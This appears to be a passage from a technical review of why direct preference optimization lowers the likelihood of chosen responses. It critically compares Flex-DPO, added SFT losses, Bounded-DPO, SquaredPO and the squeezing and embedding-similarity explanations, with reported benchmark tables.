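If a fast decline in rejected responses is the trouble, the natural remedy is to slow it. Flex-DPO does this by giving the two responses separate β values:

loss = −log σ( β⁺ log(π⁺/π₀⁺) − β⁻ log(π⁻/π₀⁻) ).

Yan and colleagues kept β⁺ at 0.1 and lowered β⁻. Their justification uses the gradients with respect to raw probabilities, which exaggerate the imbalance in ordinary DPO. Flex-DPO nevertheless changes something real. Its gradients with respect to the log-probabilities are

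−vβ⁺ for log π⁺ and +vβ⁻ for log π⁻,

where v is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks as the model ranks the pair better. In ordinary DPO these are equal and opposite. With β⁻ = 0.08, the downward push on the rejected response is 80% as strong as the upward push on the chosen one. Splitting the update into two parts shows what this amounts to. For a parameter θ, the step is proportional to

v · [ β⁻ (∂log π⁺/∂θ − ∂log π⁻/∂θ) + (β⁺ − β⁻) ∂log π⁺/∂θ ].

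The first part is a DPO update and the second is SFT on the chosen response. Flex-DPO therefore blends the two in proportions set by β⁻, with 80% DPO and 20% SFT when β⁻ is 0.08, and 10% DPO and 90% SFT when it is 0.01. However, the derivation of DPO no longer applies, because the uncomputable constant Z(x) cancels only when both rewards have the same β.

Lowering β⁻ doesn't always slow the decline either, as Yan and colleagues recognized. A smaller β⁻ weakens the push on log π⁻ at first, but the push takes longer to fade. When π⁻ is small, the push is proportional to β⁻(π⁻/π₀⁻)^(β⁻), which peaks at β⁻ = 1/log(π₀⁻/π⁻). Once a rejected response has become more than about 22,000 times less probable than it was, reducing β⁻ slightly from 0.1 makes the push stronger. Over 300 tokens, that takes an average drop in log-probability of only 0.033 per token, which seven of the eight runs above exceeded.

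IPO (identity preference optimization) replaces DPO's loss with the squared difference between the gap in log-ratios and a target value. SLiC (sequence likelihood calibration) stops widening the gap between a pair's log-probabilities once it is large enough, and adds a small SFT term.

| Method | MATH, 5 | SuperCLUE, 5 | MATH, 4 or 5 | SuperCLUE, 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 29.9 | 80.2 | 37.5 | 86.6 |
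| Flex-DPO | 30.1 | 81.2 | 38.0 | 86.7 |
| IPO | 30.0 | 80.5 | 37.7 | 85.9 |
| SLiC | 29.3 | 79.7 | 38.7 | 84.5 |

Flex-DPO scored 0.1 to 1.0 points higher than DPO, a difference of one to eleven questions. If the runs are treated as independent samples, the standard error of each difference is 1.4 to 1.7 points. The models answered the same questions, which makes the comparison somewhat more precise, but even if their results differed on only 10% of the questions, the standard error would be 0.7 points on MATH and 1.0 on SuperCLUE. None of the gains is distinguishable from chance. Yan and colleagues wrote that Flex-DPO "consistently outperforms" the other three methods, but SLiC beat it on one of the four measures.

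The DPO row is identical to the fully on-policy row in the first table, so the test appears to use the data on which, according to the paper, the 3D-properties are mildest. Testing on the mixtures that damaged the 13B model would have been more informative.

It is also unclear which version of Flex-DPO produced these scores. In June 2024, Yan and colleagues gave β⁻ as 0.01. Their revision reports identical scores with β⁻ = 0.08, though in the text they still recommend 0.01 for mathematics. The discrepancy matters because one setting is mostly DPO and the other mostly SFT.

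The evidence from poetry is a little better. Yan and colleagues trained models to write Chinese poems in strict traditional forms and scored the poems using rules, such as whether they had the right number of lines. Performance rose as β⁻ fell from 0.1, peaked near 0.08 and then declined. They suspected that a very low β⁻ makes DPO behave like SFT and generalize less well, which is what the split of the update would suggest. But the best setting is close to ordinary DPO, which would be surprising if equal weighting were a fundamental flaw.

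### Adding an SFT loss

The second fix adds a term that rewards the model directly for making the chosen response probable:

loss = DPO loss − γ log π⁺.

The gradient with respect to log π⁺ becomes −(w + γ), where w is DPO's own fading weight. However small w gets, a push of γ remains. This follows whether or not one accepts the rest of the gradient argument. (The printed loss has the wrong sign on the new term, and would push the chosen response down. The revised derivative is correct.)

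Yan and colleagues announced a test of this fix on language models but gave no score for it. The closest method in their results is SLiC, which includes an SFT term with a weight of 0.1. SLiC did better than DPO on one measure and worse on three.

Other researchers had already used the idea. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) credits Pang and colleagues with introducing it in 2024. Meta's safeguard in Llama 3 was also a term of this kind. *A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) lists two published methods that include such a term, IRPO and CPO. IRPO divides the term by the length of the response and CPO doesn't, so the term's weights in different papers aren't comparable.

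An outside test found a small benefit. In *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*, Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026) used the added loss as a baseline for their own method. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with five different weights for this loss, and 0.03 worked best. The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 24.3% to 26.1%, while the raw win rate stayed at 21.9%. The 1.8-point gain may overstate the benefit, since they picked the weight on AlpacaEval 2 itself. The share of pairs in which the model gave the chosen response the higher likelihood rose only from 55.9% to 56.3%.

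*Rethinking DPO* argues that the results are this modest because an SFT loss weighted heavily enough to fully correct DPO's shortcomings also dominates the update. Flex-DPO faces the same trade-off as β⁻ approaches zero.

### Against reward models and PPO

Yan and colleagues also trained a reward model and a DPO model from Baichuan2-33B on the same general preference data. They tracked how often each model ranked the chosen response above the rejected one in pairs held back from training. The reward model's accuracy rose steadily, while DPO's fluctuated. In a second pass through the MATH pairs, DPO reached 100% accuracy on its training data, a sign of overfitting.

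They attributed the difference to reward models not having the 3D-properties. But the two losses have identical gradients with respect to the rewards, so the cause has to be something else, perhaps how the two models compute a reward. Ranking accuracy also doesn't measure the quality of the text a model writes.

For that, they compared DPO with PPO on the poems and on advertising slogans, with 1,000 test prompts for each task.

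| Measure | Before | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poem: number of lines | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| Poem: words per line | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| Poem: rhyme | 0.64 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Poem: tone pattern | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| Poem: title | 0.51 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| Slogan: word count | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| Slogan: content | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.78 |

PPO did better than DPO on six of the seven measures. Most of the gaps are modest compared with DPO's gains over the starting model, but the gap for titles is large. This is decent evidence that PPO was the better method for these tasks. The results give little indication of why, because PPO has a separate reward model and also learns from fresh responses throughout training, and either could explain its advantage.

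The same poems are evidence against the proposed cause. In 2024, Yan and colleagues reported that models trained with IPO and SLiC show the 3D-properties less severely than models trained with DPO, but write worse poems. They tentatively suggested that the poems were worse because the two methods stray too far from the Bradley-Terry model. If so, the severity of the 3D-properties is a poor guide to which method will work better.

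In the revision, Yan and colleagues acknowledged that their tasks were limited in scope, that the fixes need testing on larger models and more varied data, and that other factors may contribute to DPO's weaker results. Gopalan (2025), in *Your DPO Algorithm is Secretly a Misspecified Reward Estimator*, proposed that one such factor is the finite number of parameters in real models. Gopalan argued that DPO's theory is sound for a model that can represent any distribution, but that how badly DPO fails in a real model depends on the preference data.

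## Competing explanations of falling likelihoods

The exploding gradient cancels out, but chosen responses still become less probable in many DPO runs. Other researchers have offered at least five explanations, which lead to different remedies.

### A loss that favours suppression

Two months before Yan and colleagues, Feng and colleagues (2024) reached a similar conclusion in *Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of DPO*. They studied the gradient of the DPO loss as a vector field and found that the loss lowers the probability of rejected responses faster than it raises that of chosen ones. This result is close to Yan and colleagues' first corollary and has the same weakness, since the imbalance depends on using raw probabilities.

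In *Rethinking DPO*, Jay Hyeon Cho and colleagues attribute the falling likelihoods to the curvature of the logarithm. Suppose the chosen response has a probability of 0.4 and the rejected one 0.1. Raising the first by 0.05 widens the gap between the log-ratios by 0.12, while lowering the second by 0.05 widens it by 0.69. But this comparison assumes that training moves the two probabilities by equal raw amounts, which it doesn't.

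Another part of their argument is more convincing. A log-probability cannot rise above zero, but it can fall without limit. If a chosen response starts at −100, raising its log-probability can add at most 100 to the gap, and any further increase must come from lowering that of the rejected response. The loss can approach its minimum as π⁻ goes to zero even if π⁺ stays low. This explains why long training can push rejected responses down much further than it lifts chosen ones, but not why the chosen ones fall.

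Cho and colleagues did observe such a fall when they trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model for 100 epochs on 1% of UltraFeedback. Their remedy, Bounded-DPO, replaces π⁻ in the loss with the mixture

λπ⁻ + (1 − λ)π₀⁻.

The mixture's probability for the rejected response can't drop below (1 − λ)π₀⁻, so the model soon gains little by suppressing that response further. For a single pair, π⁺ provably never falls below (1 − λ)π₀⁺ as long as the loss keeps falling. With λ = 0.5, the preferred setting, the chosen response keeps at least half its original probability.

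A drawback of Bounded-DPO is that its downward push on the rejected response weakens as that response becomes less probable. In the gradient, the downward push on log π⁻ equals the upward push on log π⁺ multiplied by λπ⁻/(λπ⁻ + (1 − λ)π₀⁻). With λ = 0.5, this factor starts at 0.5 and drops to 0.09 once the rejected response is ten times less probable. In a 300-token response, this requires an average fall in log-probability of less than 0.01 per token. On long responses, Bounded-DPO therefore soon becomes close to SFT on the chosen response, though with a smaller weight than many added SFT losses have.

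Bounded-DPO scored higher than DPO on IFEval, with 27.2 against 25.3 for a 0.5-billion-parameter model and 74.3 against 72.7 for a 7-billion-parameter one. The gains are encouraging but could be due to chance, because Cho and colleagues ran each configuration once and, with 541 prompts, each score has a standard error of about 2 points.

### Responses that are too alike

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Noam Razin and colleagues look for the cause in the preference pairs. They show that the likelihood of the chosen response can collapse even when the training set is one prompt and each response is one token. Each prompt asked the model whether it agreed with a statement. The table gives averages over ten prompts, at the point where the chosen token's likelihood had fallen furthest.

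| Model | Chosen | Rejected | Probability of chosen token | Some tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.03 | other spellings of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | "sure", "Maybe", "No", "Never" |
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | "Yes", "No" after a space |

In the last row, a model trained to prefer "No" to "Never" ends up producing "Yes" instead. This happens because DPO shifts the model's internal representation of the text in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's, making tokens whose vectors point that way more likely. When the two tokens mean nearly the same thing, the subtraction removes much of what their vectors share, and what remains can point towards an unrelated or opposite token.

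For longer responses, the representations at every position matter too. Let H⁺ be the sum of the representations the model produces while reading the chosen response, and H⁻ the same sum for the rejected one. Razin and colleagues defined the *centered hidden embedding similarity* (CHES) score as

CHES = H⁺ · H⁻ − |H⁺|².

A high score means the model represents the two responses similarly, and their theory predicts a larger fall in the likelihood of the chosen response. To test this, they ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback by score and trained models on separate subsets of 512 pairs. The likelihood of the chosen responses fell further in subsets with higher scores and rose in those with low scores. Edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into the other, did not predict the falls.

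In their most worrying experiment, they used DPO solely to train models to refuse unsafe prompts, and the models became less safe. They sampled two responses to each prompt from the model itself and marked refusals as preferred over compliance. For over 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's from 80.5% to 54.8%. The rates fell similarly on test prompts.

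The remedy is to filter the data. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores raised refusal rates more than adding an SFT loss did. Keeping up to 15% of pairs also worked. The filter mostly removed pairs of two refusals or two compliant answers, which carry little information about whether to refuse. Yet training on either kind alone reduced refusals about as much as training on the full dataset.

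### Squeezing towards the likeliest token

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, describe a *squeezing effect* that occurs when training lowers the probability of an already improbable token. The softmax gradient lowers that token's logit and raises every other token's logit in proportion to that token's own current probability. The most likely token's logit therefore rises the most, and its probability increases while the probabilities of nearly all the others fall.

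Suppose the likeliest next token has a probability of 0.8, the chosen token 0.1 and the rejected token 0.01, with 90 other tokens sharing the rest. One gradient step of size 1 has these effects:

| | Before | Push rejected down only | Also push chosen up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likeliest token | 0.800 | 0.897 | 0.686 |
| Chosen token | 0.100 | 0.056 | 0.233 |
| Rejected token | 0.010 | 0.002 | 0.003 |
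| 90 other tokens | 0.090 | 0.045 | 0.077 |

In the middle column, the rejected token loses only 0.008 in probability, but the most likely token gains 0.097, nearly half of it from the chosen token. The last column shows why this effect can't fully explain falling likelihoods. DPO also pushes the chosen token up, and in a single softmax the two pushes cancel on every other logit. Razin and colleagues made this objection and proved that the chosen token never loses probability in the linear, single-token setting that Ren and Sutherland analysed.

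The objection is weaker for whole responses. Once the chosen and rejected responses diverge, their tokens follow different text. At each later position in the rejected response, training lowers the probability of the rejected token without raising that of a chosen token in the same context, so squeezing can happen there.

To look for it, Ren and Sutherland trained Pythia and Qwen models of up to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 pairs. They tracked the chosen and rejected responses, along with paraphrases and other texts that never appeared in training. All of these became less probable during DPO. But the log-probability of a "greedy" response, made by taking the model's most likely token at each position of the chosen response, rose from −113 to −63 within eight epochs. This was faster than the chosen responses' log-probability had risen during SFT.

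This is strong evidence that the model's predictions became more concentrated, but weaker evidence that the tokens it *originally* favoured gained probability, because the most likely token can change during training. The model also wouldn't necessarily write the greedy response, since each token in it is predicted from the preceding tokens of the real chosen response rather than from the model's own earlier picks.

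Their counterintuitive remedy is to run SFT on both the chosen and rejected responses before DPO. The rejected responses are then no longer improbable, so lowering their likelihood causes less squeezing. Before DPO, the model was slightly worse than one with ordinary SFT, winning 47% of comparisons with either ChatGPT or Claude as the judge. After two epochs of DPO, it won 65% with ChatGPT as the judge but only 52% with Claude. After four epochs, it won 69% and 60%, respectively.

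Ren's thesis, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, also connects squeezing to models that repeat themselves, and proposes a score to identify harmful tokens before an update. Other work restrains the downward push on rejected responses. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), on models that handle images and text, attributes squeezing to "easy negatives", rejected responses that the model already finds improbable. On this view, preference optimization itself is sound, but DPO's fading weight often doesn't shrink the gradients of easy negatives enough. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) describes a method that uses prior knowledge to soften the push.

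### No constraint outside the data

*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach and colleagues, 2026) offers a more abstract explanation. The derivation of DPO starts from an objective that penalizes drift from the reference model across all possible responses. The paper proves that an objective penalizing drift only on responses in the dataset leads to the same loss. This is because the loss compares two responses from the dataset and doesn't include the penalty on any others.

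The second objective can favor making both responses less probable. If t is π/π₀, the factor by which a response's probability has changed, DPO's penalty on each response is proportional to t log t. This is negative when t is between 0 and 1 and lowest at t = 1/e, or about 0.37. Summed over all responses, the penalties can't be negative, because some responses must gain the probability that others lose. The second objective sums them over only two responses, so making both less probable gives a negative total, which acts as a bonus. If some unseen response has a reward at least as high as theirs, the best solution cuts both to 37% of their original probability or less.

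This theorem describes the best solution to an objective, and Pipano and colleagues acknowledged that it leaves out how training reaches that solution. DPO's loss is consistent with the harmless objective too. The theorem shows precisely how little the loss controls, but it doesn't explain what makes likelihoods fall when a real model is trained.

Their remedy, SquaredPO, uses the penalty ½(log t)², which is lowest at t = 1, where nothing has changed. The loss becomes

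−log σ( β(log t⁺)/t⁺ − β(log t⁻)/t⁻ ),

where t⁺ and t⁻ are the factors for the chosen and rejected responses. It resembles DPO with a β that grows as a response becomes less probable.

In a comparison of DPO and SquaredPO, Llama-3-8B-Instruct was trained for four epochs on TL;DR, a dataset of summaries of Reddit posts. Of the chosen responses that became less probable in the first epoch of DPO, 99.63% kept falling in every later epoch. With SquaredPO, the figure was 4.21%. In the other setting, a small Qwen model trained on UltraFeedback, the DPO figure was much lower, at 35.57%, and the SquaredPO figure was 1.64%.

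GPT-4 compared the Llama models' summaries with those of the starting model:

| Epochs | DPO win rate | SquaredPO win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8% | 50.8% |
| 2 | 45.0% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 34.7% | 51.0% |

SquaredPO avoided DPO's decline but barely improved on the starting model. Its formula suggests why. The term (log t⁺)/t⁺ peaks when the chosen response is e ≈ 2.7 times as probable as before, a tiny change for a long text, and any further rise makes the loss worse. On the rejected side, (log t⁻)/t⁻ grows quickly in magnitude. At the experiments' β of 0.01, the loss is almost zero once the response is 150 times less probable, a point at which DPO's loss would have hardly changed. SquaredPO may therefore work largely by stopping early. A comparison with DPO at a higher β, or with fewer training steps, would test this.

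### A fall that should happen anyway

Rafailov and colleagues argued in *From r to Q* that some decline in likelihood is normal after SFT on the chosen responses, because those responses then resemble the model's own samples. Ren and Sutherland found that longer SFT made the fall during DPO worse.

SFT can't be a necessary cause, because Razin and colleagues also saw the likelihood of chosen tokens collapse in models trained without it. The argument also doesn't guarantee that the fall is harmless. Rafailov and colleagues warned that DPO was lowering the likelihood of all the data in favour of "extrapolated responses", which could cause overfitting. This account implies that success should be measured by what the model writes rather than by the chosen response's likelihood.

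### Loss, data or softmax?

The CHES experiment is the best evidence about the cause. With the loss and the model held fixed, training on some preference pairs made chosen responses more probable and training on others made them less probable, so the loss alone can't determine the direction. But Bounded-DPO and SquaredPO reduced the fall in likelihood without changing the data, so the loss matters too. The loss allows both responses in a pair to become less probable, and the pairs and the model's representations determine whether they do.

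Squeezing and similarity are more compatible than the dispute suggests. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, the theorem for longer responses compares each position in the chosen response with each position in the rejected one. The effect of one on the other is the similarity of their representations times a coefficient. Call the next tokens a and b, and the model's predictions at the two positions p and q. Multiplied out, the coefficient is

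[1 if a = b, otherwise 0] − q(a) − p(b) + Σ p(i)q(i).

The final sum is large when both positions have the same likely next token. Lowering b's probability then raises that token's probability at the rejected position, which is squeezing. Because the two positions have similar representations, the token also becomes more probable at the chosen position, which lowers a's probability. The theorem simplifies real networks by treating the representations as freely trainable, but under that assumption the two explanations describe parts of one process.

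The squeezing and similarity explanations still differ on which pairs are dangerous. Squeezing should be worst when the rejected response is improbable, as in off-policy data. But training on on-policy responses in the refusal experiment still did severe damage, and in Yan and colleagues' Baichuan runs, the likelihood of chosen responses fell only with fully on-policy pairs. Both results favour the similarity explanation. Ren and Sutherland's extra SFT doesn't settle the matter, because it could change the representations as well as the probabilities. A cleaner test would vary the rejected response's starting probability among pairs with equal CHES scores, then vary the scores at equal probability. Measuring how much the upward and downward pushes each change log π⁺ would also show whether the downward push dominates the update.

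### Where the lost probability goes

Yan and colleagues propose that DPO causes dispersion, in which probability scatters over unseen responses. Cho and colleagues offered support for this by showing that the combined probability of the chosen and rejected responses fell during DPO. That measurement shows how much probability the pair lost, but not whether it spread over many other responses or went to a single one.

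The rise in the likelihood of Ren and Sutherland's greedy response is evidence against scattering, at least at the level of tokens, because scattering would flatten the model's predictions and theirs became sharper. But the probability doesn't always go to the token that was most likely at the start. In Razin and colleagues' first example, that token was "Yes", at 0.99. Squeezing and the direct push on "Yes" as the chosen token should both have raised its probability, but it fell to 0.03. The geometry of the token vectors explains this better, and most of the tokens that gained probability were related ones. The example shows likelihood displacement without squeezing towards the token that was most likely at the start, although *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space* treats squeezing and displacement as the same thing.

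Pipano and colleagues' second objective moves the spare probability to the unseen response with the highest reward. DPO's data contain no ratings of unseen responses, so this result doesn't predict which one would gain probability in practice.

Researchers could compare these predictions by saving the model's full next-token distribution at each position before and after a few updates. The scattering account predicts that entropy rises, meaning the distributions become flatter. The squeezing account predicts that a token's gain in probability depends on its initial probability, whereas the geometric account predicts that it depends on how well the token's vector aligns with the difference between the chosen and rejected vectors. To study whole responses, researchers would also need to sample from the model, because a small shift in an early token's probability can change the rest of the response.

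### When a fall does harm

Razin and colleagues call displacement *benign* when the responses that gain probability are as good as the chosen one, and *catastrophic* when they are much worse. A shift from "Yes" to "yes" is benign, while a shift from refusing an unsafe request to helping with it is catastrophic. Displacement is more likely to favor a bad response in mathematics, where a problem usually has one right answer, than in summarization, where a text can be summarized well in many ways. Razin and colleagues suggest that displacement is often benign in general instruction-following, where DPO has a good record.

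The amount of training also mattered in the TL;DR runs. After one epoch of DPO, many chosen responses had become much less probable, but the model's summaries were no worse than before. By the fourth epoch, the summaries lost about two comparisons in three. Overfitting could have caused both the continuing fall in likelihood and the bad summaries, so the timing doesn't prove that one led to the other.

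A strong downward push on rejected responses is not always harmful. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) separates DPO's updates into the part that raises the likelihood of chosen responses and the part that lowers the likelihood of rejected ones. In its experiments, the downward part restrained the upward part early in training and later shaped the model's behaviour on unfamiliar data. This may help explain why DPO generalizes better than SFT. Remedies that weaken the downward part could lose some of that benefit.

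The argument in *From r to Q* suggests a baseline for deciding whether a fall is excessive. Before training, developers could sample responses from the reference model and keep them out of training. The average log-probability of these responses will fall too, so developers could measure how much further the chosen responses fall. A large excess would suggest a problem with the pairs or the loss. Judges would still have to compare the reference and trained models' answers, since even a fall of ordinary size can move probability from refusals to harmful instructions.
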